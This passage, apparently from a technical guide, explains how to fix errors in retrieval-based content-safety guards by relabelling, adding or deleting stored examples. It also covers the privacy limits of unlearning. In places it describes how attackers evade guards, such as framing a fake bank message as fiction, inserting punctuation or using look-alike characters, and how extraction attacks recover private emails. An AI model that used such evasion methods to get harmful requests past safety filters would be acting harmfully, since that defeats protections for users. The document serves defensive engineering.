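If the neighbours are distant and unrelated to the query, the memory has no relevant example. Geirhos and colleagues found that photographs from 64 classes absent from ImageNet lay much farther from their 100 nearest neighbours than ordinary test images did. Typical distances depend on the encoder, so the reviewer should compare the query's distance from its neighbours with the distances for queries the guard handles correctly. The repair is to add examples, which the next section covers.

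If a neighbour makes much the same request as the query but has the label "safe", the label is probably wrong, and relabelling the neighbour is the right repair. For example, the nearest stored prompt might ask for the same message as part of a film script, and the person who labelled it might have believed the message really was for a film.

The neighbours may also resemble the input in ways that don't bear on its label. For example, they could all be harmless requests for scenes in novels, which the encoder has grouped by their literary framing. Their labels are correct, and changing them would make the guard block harmless requests from novelists. Rajani and colleagues found this problem in BERT, which had to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. One sentence described a man in a white shirt and an orange shirt jumping into the air, and the other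 said his feet weren't touching the ground. BERT wrongly answered "contradiction". Most of the nearest training examples had that label, but they had little in common with this pair except that they mentioned colours.

Retraining BERT with extra sentence pairs, which people had minimally edited to change the correct answer, fixed that error. But BERT then associated the word "not" with contradiction, so its accuracy dropped by 10% on pairs that contained a negation and whose correct answer was "entailment". A company that repairs its encoder should therefore expect to repeat the diagnosis afterwards. Adding harmful prompts with a literary framing is an easier first attempt, and works if the encoder places them closer to the query than it places the harmless ones.

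In the remaining case, the neighbours are relevant and correctly labelled, but the answer contradicts their labels. This can happen when a trained model also influences the answer, but not when the answer is decided purely by a vote among neighbours that all agree. The reviewer can test whether the labels affect the answer by reversing those of the retrieved examples in a copy of the system and running the query again. If the answer stays the same, relabelling won't help, and the company has to change how the examples affect the output or retrain the model.

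When the system includes a trained classifier, the classifier's past mistakes are also useful. Schmaltz and Beam (2020), in *Exemplar Auditing for Multi-Label Biomedical Text Classification*, predicted billing codes from hospital discharge notes. For each predicted code, they looked up the nearest stored example of four kinds: correctly assigned, correctly withheld, wrongly assigned and wrongly withheld. If a guard's query lies closest to a stored harmful prompt that the classifier misclassifies as safe, the classifier probably tends to miss similar prompts. The stored label is already right, so it doesn't need relabelling.

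With the best encoder, the visual memory's voting classified fewer than 84% of ImageNet's test images correctly, but the correct label appeared among the 100 nearest neighbours for about 98%. In most errors, then, the correct label was present but outvoted, and a missing example was rarely the cause. The company's guard has only two labels, and almost any 100 neighbours will include both, so the company can't use this check and somebody has to read the prompts.

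### Searching the whole memory for bad examples

Diagnosing one complaint at a time leaves other bad examples in place. Geirhos and colleagues searched for them systematically with a procedure they call memory pruning. They used every ImageNet training image as a query against the memory of those same images and retrieved its 100 nearest neighbours, excluding the image itself. Since they knew each query's correct label, they could count how many times each stored image had contributed to a wrong decision.

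They then tried two remedies. "Hard" pruning removed the 26,257 images, about 2% of the memory, that had each contributed to at least 128 wrong decisions. "Soft" pruning kept every image but reduced the voting weight of those that had contributed to any wrong decisions. It multiplied each one's weight by 1.75/(1 + v), where v is the number of wrong decisions the image contributed to. One wrong decision reduces the weight to 0.88 of its normal value, ten reduce it to 0.16 and a hundred to 0.02.

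| Voting rule | No pruning | Hard pruning | Soft pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 83.2% | 83.3% | 83.6% |
| Distance | 83.3% | 83.4% | 83.6% |
| Softmax | 83.6% | 83.6% | 83.9% |
| Rank | 83.6% | 83.7% | 84.1% |

With rank voting, hard pruning corrected about 50 more of the 50,000 test images, and soft pruning corrected about 250 more. The gains were small, but they required no training, and soft pruning helped under all four rules. To keep the choice of k from favouring one method, the researchers reported each method's best result for any k up to 100.

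Soft pruning might not be enough to fix the company's prompt. If the nearest example has contributed to ten wrong decisions and the others to none, its weight drops from 0.50 to 0.08, but "safe" still wins by 0.53 to 0.50. "Unsafe" would not win until the nearest example had contributed to 17 wrong decisions. Pruning only removes weight from "safe", whereas correcting the label also adds weight to "unsafe".

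A high count doesn't prove that a label is wrong, either. The count isn't divided by the number of times an example was retrieved, so an example that is retrieved often can have a high count even if it is right most of the time. A correctly labelled attack that closely resembles harmless prompts could also have a high count, even though the guard needs it. It would be safer to have people review the examples with high counts.

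Rajani and colleagues tried to find wrong labels directly. They deliberately mislabelled 10% of their 1,666 training pairs, ran new sentence pairs through BERT, and flagged the nearest training example whenever its label differed from BERT's prediction. This found 73% of the wrong labels, and 84% of the flagged examples really were wrong. A person would therefore review about 145 examples to find about 122 of the 167 errors. To find as many by ranking the training examples by how badly the network fitted them, a person would have to review about 65% of the dataset. Because the method compares a training label with a prediction, a company could run it on ordinary, unlabelled traffic. However, it needs a trained classifier, and it misses a wrong label when the classifier makes the same mistake.

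Dang, Nguyen and Inoue (2025), in *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels*, used neighbours both to find wrong labels and to replace them. Their method finds each example's nearest neighbours in a separate set of 1,000 labelled examples, and treats the example as suspicious if few of them share its label. If more than 80% of the neighbours agree on one label, the method automatically gives the suspicious example that label.

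The method worked best with several classes and an encoder trained for the task. When a tenth of the labels were random errors, a BERT model trained on the data detected them with 89.2% accuracy among search results in eight categories, but only 73.2% among film reviews labelled positive or negative. With embeddings from the general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was 61.9% for the search results and 29.5% for the reviews. Many guards have two labels and a general-purpose encoder, the combination with the lowest accuracy here.

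Automatic relabelling also had mixed effects. A network retrained on the film reviews with clusters of wrong labels, which imitate a deliberate attack, scored 85.98%. Removing the suspicious reviews before retraining raised the score to 87.76%, while relabelling them lowered it to 84.73%. On the search results, relabelling scored 83.38% and removal 81.53%. These scores come from retrained networks, so results might differ for a voting memory, but they are a good reason not to let a program relabel a guard's examples without human supervision.

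*Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) models the usual spread of each class's embeddings and flags the outliers, rather than counting neighbours' labels. It catches more wrong labels than an earlier method based on the classifier's confidence. People still have to separate errors from ambiguous cases. *An Embedding is Worth a Thousand Noisy Labels* (2024) shows photographs of both kinds, each with its three nearest neighbours. Some are plainly mislabelled, while others show subjects from two classes, such as a dog playing with a cat, so no single label is right. A guard's memory will contain ambiguous prompts too.

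### How many labels have to change

Suppose the reviewer finds that the nearest stored prompt is harmful. Changing its label to "unsafe" changes the vote from 0.95 safe and 0.50 unsafe to 0.45 safe and 1.00 unsafe, so the guard blocks the query. Relabelling an example of weight w changes the margin between two labels by 2w, because one label loses w and the other gains it. The original margin was 0.45, so relabelling a single example reverses the decision if its weight is above 0.225. The nearest and third-nearest prompts, with weights of 0.50 and 0.25, meet this condition, but the fourth-nearest, at 0.20, doesn't.

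The size of the new margin also matters. If the third-nearest prompt were the mislabelled one, correcting it would block the query, but only by 0.75 to 0.70. A slightly reworded attack might swap the third and fourth neighbours, and then "safe" would win by the same amount. Correcting the nearest prompt leaves a margin of 0.55, which is much harder to overturn.

The calculation is simpler when every neighbour has one vote. Suppose a neighbours vote "safe" and b vote "unsafe", with a margin of m = a − b. Relabelling r of the "safe" neighbours as "unsafe" makes the vote a − r against b + r. "Unsafe" wins when b + r > a − r, or r > m/2, so the smallest number of labels to change is m/2 rounded down, plus 1.

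Reversing a 3–2 vote therefore takes one change, and reversing a 5–0 vote takes three. With 100 neighbours, a 60–40 vote takes 11 changes and a unanimous one takes 51. Rank voting requires fewer changes if the wrong labels belong to the closest examples. Two changes can then reverse a unanimous vote of five, and 11 can reverse a unanimous vote of 100. For the same reason, a few wrong labels close to a query do more damage under rank voting.

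The formula identifies which label changes would block the prompt, but a person must decide whether the existing labels are wrong. Changing a correct label to get the desired answer would cause errors on other queries that retrieve the same example.

### When a language model overrides the labels

This arithmetic doesn't apply to Class-RAG, where a language model makes the decision. When Chen and colleagues reversed every stored label in the flipped-library test from the previous section, 99.49% of the safe prompts became "unsafe", but only 12.29% of the unsafe ones became "safe". A model that relied only on its examples would have reversed nearly all its answers in both directions.

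Chen and colleagues attribute this to Llama 3's safety training, which is plausible, but their test doesn't rule out other explanations. A model that answered "unsafe" whenever its examples conflicted with its own judgement would produce much the same numbers. It could have learned to do this from safety training, or from Chen and colleagues' fine-tuning on about 61,000 prompts with their ordinary labels. Repeating the test on a model without safety training would help to separate these causes.

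If Class-RAG wrongly blocks a question about how to kill a frozen computer program, the obvious edit is to store that question as "safe", but the model may still block it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the system struggles to follow safe examples and list this as future work. The 12.29% figure comes from prompts that really were unsafe, where the model was right not to follow the safe examples, so it doesn't measure how often such edits would succeed. A harmless prompt that sounds dangerous might be easier to unblock, but the test had only three wrongly blocked prompts, too few to tell. An operator would have to try the edit on its own false alarms.

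Research on other language models suggests that they follow contrary labels only partly. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave eight models of 1 to 12 billion weights a few examples with reversed labels. With eight examples of film-review sentiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the reversed answer 52.6% of the time, compared with 7.5% when the labels were correct. For hate speech, the rate rose only from 33.2% to 46.3%. The safety-related task thus shifted by 13 percentage points and the sentiment task by 45, which fits Chen and colleagues' explanation, although one dataset of each type can't confirm it. (The paper's headline result is that models "override" label meanings exactly 0% of the time. It counts only answers that match both the true label and its opposite, so any model would score zero.)

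*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports a more positive result, that all the models tested could learn reversed labels from examples. The two findings are compatible because "learn" in that paper means that examples improved the score on the reversed task, and a model can improve without following the new labels every time.

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, measured separately how much a model's preference between labels followed the examples and how much it followed the meaning of the label words. They gave models twelve labelled sentences on ordinary topics, such as animals and food, first with the natural labels and then with the labels swapped, and compared the results. With the labels swapped, the two influences almost cancelled out in the smallest Qwen3 model, which has 0.6 billion weights. The 8-billion-weight model favoured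 the label that matched the examples by nearly 3 to 1. The version of the 4-billion-weight model trained to follow instructions favoured it by only about 1.7 to 1.

Meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar" avoid some of this conflict. The 8-billion-weight model favoured the correct meaningless label by about 11 to 1. A guard could use neutral codes instead of "safe" and "unsafe", but this might not help if the model has learned to recognise the dangerous content itself. Class-RAG would also need more fine-tuning, because it learned to answer with the original words.

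Another option is to bypass the language model when the neighbours agree. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, had language models sort political texts into categories with the help of retrieved examples. On the two tasks where retrieval helped most, a simple vote by the same neighbours achieved 74% to 93% of the improvement. When the neighbours were unanimous, the vote did at least as well as the language models. A company could therefore release a prompt when its neighbours are close and unanimous, and send the mixed cases to the model. Under this rule the stored "safe" labels, including any wrong ones, would have full effect.

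### Changing many labels for a new policy

Sometimes the labels were correct, but the company later changes its policy. Suppose it has blocked all questions about picking locks and now decides to allow them. Every stored prompt on the subject needs a new label. If the company relabels them one at a time, the guard's answers will depend on which prompts have new labels so far. When a question has five lock-picking neighbours with equal votes, the answer changes only after three of them are relabelled. The company should prepare the new labels in a copy of the memory and switch to it in one step.

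When a language-model guard gets a new rule in its prompt, the examples it retrieves need relabelling too. Mishra and colleagues tested this on reports of political violence in Pakistan by swapping the labels "assassination" and "terrorism". They measured how well the models followed the new scheme using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. When they changed the written definitions but left the old labels on the retrieved examples, Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.392. When they changed the examples' labels too, it scored 0.793, close to the 0.806 it had achieved under the original scheme. Relabelling the examples improved the scores of both models on all three collections of texts, by 0.114 to 0.401.

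Fine-tuning made the old scheme harder to replace. Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned two smaller models on the original labels, then gave them reassigned definitions without examples. Both models used the old labels more often than before fine-tuning, by 5 to 29 percentage points depending on the model and the texts. A company that has fine-tuned its guard on an old policy should expect similar difficulty. These experiments reassigned labels systematically, so they don't show how a model responds to one corrected example.

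Guards have trouble with new policies too. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests them with images that one policy allows and another forbids, and reports that they often fall back on a generic unsafe category. *SafePyramid* (2026) is a similar benchmark for text, in which the guard must name every rule that a conversation breaks, including rules from unfamiliar policies. *SingGuard* (2026) addresses the problem by training a guard on the same content under different rules, working out the correct label again each time. It uses an example labelled "unsafe" only after checking that a current rule forbids it.

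The same check would work for a stored memory. For each lock-picking prompt, a reviewer would look for a current rule that forbids it and change the label to "safe" if there is none. A prompt about breaking into a particular neighbour's house would stay "unsafe" under the rule against burglary. The reviewer would also need to revise the stored explanations in the same way.

Chen and colleagues propose keeping a separate memory for each application, so that each can have its own policy without a separate model. Based on their flipped-library test, this seems likely to work better when a policy is stricter than the model's training than when it is more permissive. A company that wants to allow lock-picking may still have to retrain the guard, even after correctly relabelling every relevant example.

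## Adding examples to correct missed cases

Relabelling doesn't help when every stored label is correct but the memory has too few examples of an attack. Suppose the reviewer decides this is why the guard let through the request for a fake bank message, written as a scene in a novel. The obvious repair is to store that prompt with the label "unsafe". If anyone sends it again, the stored copy will be at distance 0, so it will be the nearest neighbour and each older example will move down one place in the ranking.

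| Rank | Weight | Label before | Label after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | safe | unsafe (new) |
| 1 | 0.33 | unsafe | safe |
| 2 | 0.25 | safe | unsafe |
| 3 | 0.20 | safe | safe |
| 4 | 0.17 | unsafe | safe |

"Unsafe" now wins by 0.75 to 0.70, so the guard blocks the prompt. Relabelling the nearest prompt gave a much larger margin, 1.00 to 0.45. The margin is smaller here because the safe example that used to be nearest still votes, and because the guard uses only five neighbours, so the new example displaced the fifth, which was also unsafe. If all five votes counted equally, the addition would have replaced one unsafe vote with another, and "safe" would still win by 3 to 2.

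A second unsafe example next to the first solves this. "Unsafe" then wins by 1.03 to 0.42 under rank voting and by 3 to 2 with equal votes. If all the old neighbours had been safe, adding examples nearer than any of them would have the same effect as relabelling the same number of nearest neighbours, so the numbers from the previous section apply. Rank voting or a small k suits an operator who expects to correct errors with a few examples.

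### Variants of the failed prompt

The added example has to catch rewordings of the attack, since a plain list of banned texts could block exact repeats. If a rewording lies slightly closer to the old safe example than to the new unsafe one, the new example ranks second and "safe" outscores "unsafe" by 0.87 to 0.58. The company should therefore store more than one version of the attack. If it stores two and the older neighbours keep their usual order, the guard blocks any rewording that has both versions among its five nearest neighbours, unless they rank fourth and fifth.

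Useful variants keep whatever makes the request harmful and change what an attacker could easily change. Here the harmful part is a message that real customers might believe, and the attacker could ask for it in a film script, a play or a letter. Five copies that differ only in the bank's name would lie at almost the same point, so they would add votes there without covering other wordings.

When the company has thousands of candidates, it can reduce the number by clustering. Chen and colleagues grouped prompts with similar embeddings and stored only the prompt at the centre of each group. For one set of additions, they also discarded every group containing a single prompt. This removes oddities from a large pool, but it would also remove a new attack that has appeared only once, so a person should read those prompts before discarding them.

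Examples can also come from the web. For each new class, Kang and colleagues took text from Wikipedia and searched for images by the class's name, which gave them about 700 images per ImageNet class. Many search results are wrong or irrelevant, which made plain k-NN voting less accurate. With web images in memory, k-NN classified 55.7% of ImageNet's test images correctly, while their own system, which averages the images that best match the text, reached 69.0%. A keyword search for prompts about phishing would have the same problem, because it would also return questions from people trying to avoid phishing.

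### Harmless look-alikes

Adding examples labelled "unsafe" can also change the guard's answers to harmless prompts nearby. Suppose a novelist asks for a scene in which a bank clerk spots a fake message and warns the customers. Before the repair, all five neighbours of this request were labelled "safe". If the company's two new examples are nearer to the request than any of those five, "unsafe" scores 0.83 and "safe" scores 0.62, so the guard blocks the request. Storing the request as a "safe" example reverses the result, with 0.87 for "safe" and 0.58 for "unsafe".

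The look-alike can undo the original repair, though. If the company has stored only one unsafe example and the look-alike ranks second or third among the attack's neighbours, "safe" wins again, by 0.75 to 0.70. With two unsafe examples nearer than all the old ones, "unsafe" wins wherever the look-alike ranks. The company should therefore add variants and look-alikes together, then test both kinds of query.

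A good look-alike lacks what makes the attack harmful but otherwise differs from it as little as possible. A request for a soup recipe is harmless too, but it is so unlike the attack that adding it wouldn't limit the change. A person should also be able to state the difference between the look-alike and the attack. The Class-RAG paper prints a training example in which all four retrieved prompts describe a surgeon at work. Two are labeled "unsafe" and two "safe", though nothing in their wording justifies the difference. The guard can't learn where the boundary lies from pairs like these. In another example from the paper, a stored explanation consists only of the error message "fail to query metagen". A person should read each addition, and any explanation a model has written for it, before it goes into the memory.

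Safe examples that resemble unsafe ones protect harmless prompts better in some designs than in others. When the retrieved examples vote, a safe example counts as much as an unsafe one of the same rank. Class-RAG's language model follows safe examples poorly, so they probably work less well there.

### How many examples a new kind of input needs

Researchers have measured the effect of adding examples in image recognition, content moderation, grammar checking and fact-checking. In the four main experiments, the added examples came from the same collections as the test inputs. The results therefore show what an operator can achieve with a representative sample of the new inputs. An operator who has seen only one failed prompt does not have such a sample.

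Geirhos and colleagues added photographs from 64 classes absent from ImageNet to their visual memory. Without any training, the system classified 87.4% of the new test images correctly under rank voting, and between 86.4% and 87.5% under the other rules. Accuracy on the old classes changed by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points, or about 10 to 20 of the 50,000 test images.

Locality was this good partly because of the classes chosen. The new photographs lay far from the ImageNet ones, so they were seldom among the nearest neighbours of an ImageNet query. The effects of adding examples to a guard are harder to contain because attackers deliberately make their prompts resemble harmless ones. Geirhos and colleagues don't say how many images of each new class they stored, so an operator can't learn from the experiment how many to collect.

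Their second test, which bears more directly on that question, used iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of 10,000 species of animals and plants. They stored 50 images of every species except one, which they treated as newly discovered, and then gradually added up to 50 images of it. They repeated this for each species and averaged the results. With no images of the new species, the system still found the right genus 35.2% of the time, because related species were in the memory. Its accuracy at naming the species rose substantially with the first 5 to 10 images, and adding images also improved accuracy at higher levels, such as genus and family.

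The method in this test starts at the top of the taxonomic tree and picks one group at each level until it reaches a species, rather than voting. For each candidate group, it compares the distances from the query to the group's stored images with the distances among those stored images. A statistical test scores how plausible it is that both sets of distances came from the same distribution, and the method moves to the group with the highest score. With only one stored image, the statistical test has almost nothing to compare, so the result is weak evidence of how a voting guard would respond to its first example.

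Voting also improves most with the first few examples. Geirhos and colleagues fitted a curve to the results of their largest memory, which used machine-generated labels. The fitted error rate on ImageNet is about 42% with one stored example per class, 32% with ten, 26% with a hundred and 22% with a thousand. Each tenfold increase in examples removes fewer errors than the one before.

Results with the same large memory give some evidence that adding examples can also help with inputs from a different source. With ImageNet photographs in memory, the system correctly classified 61.5% of a collection of sketches. Adding the machine-labelled photographs raised this to 68.0%, but the memory then held up to a billion images.

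### Adding 1,691 prompts to Class-RAG

Chen and colleagues ran the most relevant experiment for guards. Class-RAG initially had a precision-recall score of 0.229 on I2P++, the collection of prompts unlike its training data. This was below the 0.361 of a much smaller classifier used for comparison. The researchers then added 1,691 examples (991 safe and 700 unsafe) to the memory without retraining the classifier, and the score rose to 0.791. They repeated the test with smaller sets, each made by clustering the full set and keeping the cluster centres.

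| Examples added | Plain prompts | Average over plain and disguised prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.229 | 0.235 |
| 212 | 0.548 | 0.501 |
| 425 | 0.634 | 0.554 |
| 850 | 0.685 | 0.577 |
| 1,691 | 0.791 | 0.677 |

(One table in the paper prints the last average as 0.912, but the rows of that table average 0.677, which is also the figure in the text.)

The first 212 examples produced more than half of the improvement, but the scores hadn't levelled off by the end. The last doubling of the number of examples helped more than either of the two before it. On a second collection, which resembled the training data, the score was already 0.917 and rose only to 0.985. Adding examples therefore helps most with cases that the guard's training didn't cover well.

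The gain on I2P++ may overstate how much the guard improved. The benchmark's unsafe prompts all come from one collection, and its safe ones are captions of ordinary photographs, which Chen and colleagues assumed to be harmless. A system could score well by learning to tell captions from the other prompts, and 1,691 examples of the two styles would help it do so. The captions don't resemble the unsafe prompts, so the experiment doesn't show whether the additions would have made the guard block harmless prompts that resemble attacks. The score also measures only how well the guard ranks prompts, not how many would pass or fail at the operator's threshold.

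The disguised prompts give some guidance on which variants to store. Chen and colleagues altered the test prompts in eight ways but added ordinary prompts as examples.

| Disguise | Score before additions | Score after additions |
|---|---|---|
| Changed letter case | 0.311 | 0.843 |
| Merged words | 0.261 | 0.815 |
| Typing errors | 0.211 | 0.742 |
| Similar-looking characters | 0.165 | 0.549 |
| Inserted punctuation | 0.183 | 0.318 |

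A plain example seems to cover changes of letter case and most typing errors. It helps much less with prompts that have punctuation scattered through their words. The search may have retrieved the wrong neighbours for these prompts, or the classifier may have failed to read them, and the scores don't show which. An operator could store punctuated variants, but stripping stray punctuation before the encoder runs might work better, because it would cover every stored example at once.

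### Adding correct text to remove false alarms

Schmaltz added examples to reduce false alarms rather than missed cases, in a grammar checker that flagged good writing. The network was trained on essays by learners of English. He tested it on more of these essays, mixed with 2,000 correct sentences from news articles, and it raised many false alarms on the news sentences. He then stored 50,000 other news sentences, all labelled correct, and used them so that they could cancel the network's flags.

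His measure was F0.5, which combines precision P (the share of flags that are correct) with recall R (the share of errors the system catches) and gives more importance to precision:

F0.5 = 1.25·P·R / (0.25·P + R)

| System | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 25.04% | 29.10% | 25.76 |
| Veto, with only the essays stored | 31.29% | 20.03% | 28.13 |
| Veto, with the news sentences stored too | 65.08% | 17.62% | 42.30 |
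| News sentences used in training, no veto | 61.80% | 11.67% | 33.25 |
| News sentences used in training and stored, with veto | 68.89% | 6.39% | 23.31 |

Two changes raised the score from 25.76 to 42.30. The veto removed nearly a third of the system's correct flags and raised the score by only a little over two points. Storing the news sentences then doubled precision but removed about an eighth of the remaining correct flags. All the lost flags were on the learners' essays, since the news sentences had no errors to catch. The additions therefore had some effect outside their intended scope, though an operator with a false-alarm problem would probably accept losing some correct flags to reduce false alarms.

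Storing the sentences also did better than training on them, which scored 33.25. Schmaltz suspects that adding 50,000 correct sentences to the roughly 28,700 original training sentences made the network less likely to flag anything. He notes that weighting the training sentences differently might have reduced the problem, so the comparison slightly favors storing the sentences. The result also varied with the training method. A version of the network trained without an extra step that discourages flags in correct sentences scored 28.56 after training on the news and 40.79 once the veto was added.

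### When a new example replaces the model's answer

*Coarse-to-Fine Memory Matching for Joint Retrieval and Classification* (Schmaltz and Beam, 2020) tests adding examples to a model that checks claims against sentences from Wikipedia. Other researchers had rewritten some of the claims and some of the evidence so that the correct answer changed. When the evidence had been rewritten, the model was right only 52.5% of the time, barely better than guessing between true and false. It had apparently learned facts about the claims' subjects during training and relied on them even when the evidence contradicted them.

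The repair used a memory of past claims, each with its evidence and correct label. The memory stored each example as an embedding of how the claim and its evidence differed inside the model, so two examples could match even if they were about different people or places. Schmaltz and Beam added a separate set of rewritten examples to this memory. For new claims with altered evidence, the system replaced the model's answer with the label of the nearest added example. Accuracy on these claims rose from 52.5% to 67.1%. Across all 712 test claims, it rose from 70.8% to 78.1%, or about 52 more correct answers.

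A much cruder rule did nearly as well. It reversed the model's answer whenever the evidence had changed and the distances inside the system were unusually large. Without any added examples, it got 76.4% of the claims right, only about 12 fewer claims than the method that added them. Schmaltz and Beam don't recommend reversing answers in practice, and doing so could easily do harm on other data. But the rule's success suggests much of the improvement came from knowing when to distrust the model.

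Here it was unusually easy to determine exactly when to apply the new examples, because whoever maintains a collection of evidence can record which sentences have changed. A guard gets no such signal when an attacker rewords a request, so distance alone has to determine whether an added example applies.

### A commercial service built on added samples

Microsoft has offered customers a similar way to correct a guard. Its Azure AI Content Safety service checks text and images for harmful material. In May 2024, *Announcing Custom Categories Public Preview in Azure AI Content Safety* (Han, 2024) introduced two versions of a feature that lets customers define their own kinds of unwanted content.

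The "standard" version of Microsoft's custom categories trains a new classifier. It needs at least 50 samples of the unwanted content, and Microsoft tells customers to allow about five to ten hours for the process. The "rapid" version is closer to an edit of stored examples. The customer describes a new pattern of harmful content, called an incident, then adds samples and deploys it. The service then looks for similar content using embedding search, assisted by a small classifier. Microsoft's *Custom categories (rapid)* limits each incident to 1,000 samples and says that the customer doesn't have to train anything.

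It is unclear whether the rapid version still works as documented. The commands in Microsoft's *Use the custom categories (rapid) API (preview)* call a February 2024 version of the service's API. An October 2024 notice in Microsoft's *What's new in Azure AI Content Safety* lists the only three API versions that Microsoft would continue to support, all from September 2024. The product page, now called *Foundry Safety*, still advertises custom categories that customers train with examples, which fits the standard version better than the rapid one.

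In the rapid version, customers can add samples of what they want to block, but the guide lists no command for adding harmless look-alikes, which the standard version accepts as optional negative samples. If a rapid category blocks too much, the customer can delete some of its samples but can't add examples of what it should allow.

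## Deleting examples and what deletion leaves behind

Deleting stored examples serves some purposes better than others. When an operator wants a wrong or misleading example to stop affecting predictions, deletion takes away its vote. When a person or a copyright owner asks a company to remove their data, deletion fulfils the request only if no copy or trace survives elsewhere. When a developer wants a model to lose a capability, such as answering questions about a dangerous subject, deletion rarely works, because much of what a model can do comes from its weights.

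### Deleting the nearest neighbour

Deleting a mislabelled example may not correct an error. Suppose the stored prompt nearest to the company's harmful query has the wrong label, and a reviewer deletes it instead of relabelling it. The other four neighbours each move up one place, and the sixth-nearest prompt, which is also labelled safe, gets a vote.

| Rank | Weight | Label before | Label after |
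|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | safe | unsafe |
| 1 | 0.33 | unsafe | safe |
| 2 | 0.25 | safe | safe |
| 3 | 0.20 | safe | unsafe |
| 4 | 0.17 | unsafe | safe (formerly sixth) |

"Safe" still wins, by 0.75 to 0.70, so the guard lets the harmful prompt through. Relabelling the deleted example instead would have blocked it. Deletion helps "unsafe" only by moving the unsafe examples up the ranking, and the outcome also depends on the sixth prompt, which had no vote before. If that prompt had been unsafe, the guard would have blocked the query by 0.87 to 0.58.

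Relabelling is better than deletion when an example's text is useful and only its label is wrong. Deletion suits examples that shouldn't be in the memory under any label, such as garbled text or personal details.

### The case for exact unlearning

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of particular training data from a model. By the strictest standard, the model should then behave exactly as if it had never been trained on that data. Developers can be sure that an ordinary network meets this standard only if they retrain it without the data.

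A k-NN classifier can meet the standard without retraining. Its predictions depend on the query, the encoder's weights, the voting rule and the stored examples. If the weights never depended on a particular example, deleting that example leaves the same system that would exist if nobody had ever stored it. Geirhos and colleagues made this argument for their visual memory and described the forgetting as complete. Deletion can still harm performance on other data, although they said it does not, because the deleted example may have been helping the classifier answer nearby queries correctly.

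Geirhos and colleagues note that the argument doesn't hold if developers trained the encoder on the data to be deleted, because unlearning is then as hard as in any other network. They recommend training the encoder on a safe, general dataset and using the memory to store any data that might later need to be deleted.

In *SILO Language Models* (2023), Min, Gururangan and colleagues applied this division to copyright. They trained a language model with 1.3 billion weights on text in the public domain or under permissive software licences, such as old books, court decisions and open-source code. They put riskier text, including news, recent books and private emails, in a memory that the model searches only when it predicts. If an owner objects, the developers can delete the text without retraining the model.

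SILO's weights alone did poorly on text unlike their training data, with an average perplexity of 19.0 across eight collections. Mixing in predictions from a memory, as in kNN-LM, lowered this to 12.0. Pythia, a model of similar size trained mostly on riskier text, reached 11.3 without a memory, so the memory closed about 91% of the gap between the two models. Putting retrieved passages in the prompt instead closed 27%. On ten text-classification tasks, the memory raised SILO's average score from 57.0 to 71.1, about level with Pythia's 70.8.

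Results varied widely around these averages. SILO beat Pythia on news, emails and clinical notes but did worse on one collection of books, scoring 17.4 against Pythia's 12.6. Each of the eight collections had its own memory of up to a billion entries, built from the same kind of text as the test, so an operator with a less suitable memory should expect worse results.

Min and colleagues imitated an owner's deletion request by testing SILO on each of the seven Harry Potter novels. The memory never contained the novel being tested. When it contained the other six and many other books, average perplexity was 12.9. Deleting the six novels raised it to 16.5, close to the 17.4 that the model scored with no memory. The deletion therefore removed about four-fifths of the memory's benefit, and the remaining fifth came from the other books.

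Min and colleagues say that deleted data is "guaranteed not to contribute" to any prediction. The guarantee covers only the deleted copy, so a passage quoted in another stored book would remain. It also doesn't cover the training text. Min and colleagues warn that some of their public-domain books may still be under copyright outside the United States, and that they didn't filter personal information out of the training text. A request to remove any of that text would be as hard to honour as with any other language model.

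### When the weights have learned the example too

In *Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models*, Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023) compared how much private text a model reveals when that text is in its fine-tuning data, its stored examples, both or neither. The private text was about 500,000 emails from Enron employees. They used GPT-2 in its public form and after fine-tuning on the emails, each with and without the emails in a kNN-LM memory. They prompted each system to produce text, picked the 5,000 outputs that looked most like memorised text, and counted those that closely matched a real email. A second attack looked for phone numbers, email addresses and web addresses.

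| Training of the weights | Memory | Close matches to real emails | Personal identifiers recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public text | None | 0 | 0 |
| Public text | Emails | 591 | 35 |
| Public text, then emails | None | 620 | 28 |
| Public text, then emails | Emails | 656 | 54 |

Deleting the public model's memory reduces the close matches from 591 to 0, as expected from the argument for exact unlearning. Deleting the fine-tuned model's memory reduces them only from 656 to 620. Replacing the emails in that memory with public text reduces them slightly more, to 561, because the harmless text dilutes the model's own predictions.

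Removing only the sensitive details had the same limitation. Huang and colleagues replaced the personal identifiers in the memory but kept answering queries with a network fine-tuned on the original emails. The attack still recovered 16 to 23 identifiers, depending on the replacement text. When they fine-tuned the network on cleaned emails instead, the attack recovered at most one, and perplexity was only slightly worse.

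Storing private data in a memory instead of the weights makes it easier to delete, but no safer until then. The public model with the emails in its memory leaked more identifiers than the fine-tuned model without a memory. A guard returns only a label, so attackers can't extract text from its output, but its weights can still contain traces of its training prompts.

A company that fine-tunes its encoder on the prompts it stores may get better neighbours, but it can no longer unlearn a prompt by deleting its entry. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained an encoder only on computer-generated patterns, so it contains nobody's data, but it is much less accurate.

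### Other entries that give the same answer

Even if the weights hold nothing, the remaining examples may supply the deleted answer. Researchers have studied this in limited memory language models, which developers train to look up facts in a database rather than store them in the weights. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) tested deletion with TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors. Deletion succeeds on TOFU if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the edited model and one that never had the facts. A successor, *Co-LMLM* (2026), also unlearns by deleting entries without further training, and uses the same benchmark.

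Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, point out that a single score for a set of facts can't show which ones survive deletion, or why. They ran 12,228 tests of individual deletions on a small model with 382 million weights. In each test, they asked the same question three times, first with the full database, then with the fact deleted but search still on, and then with search off. They also deleted any entry that stated the same fact under another name.

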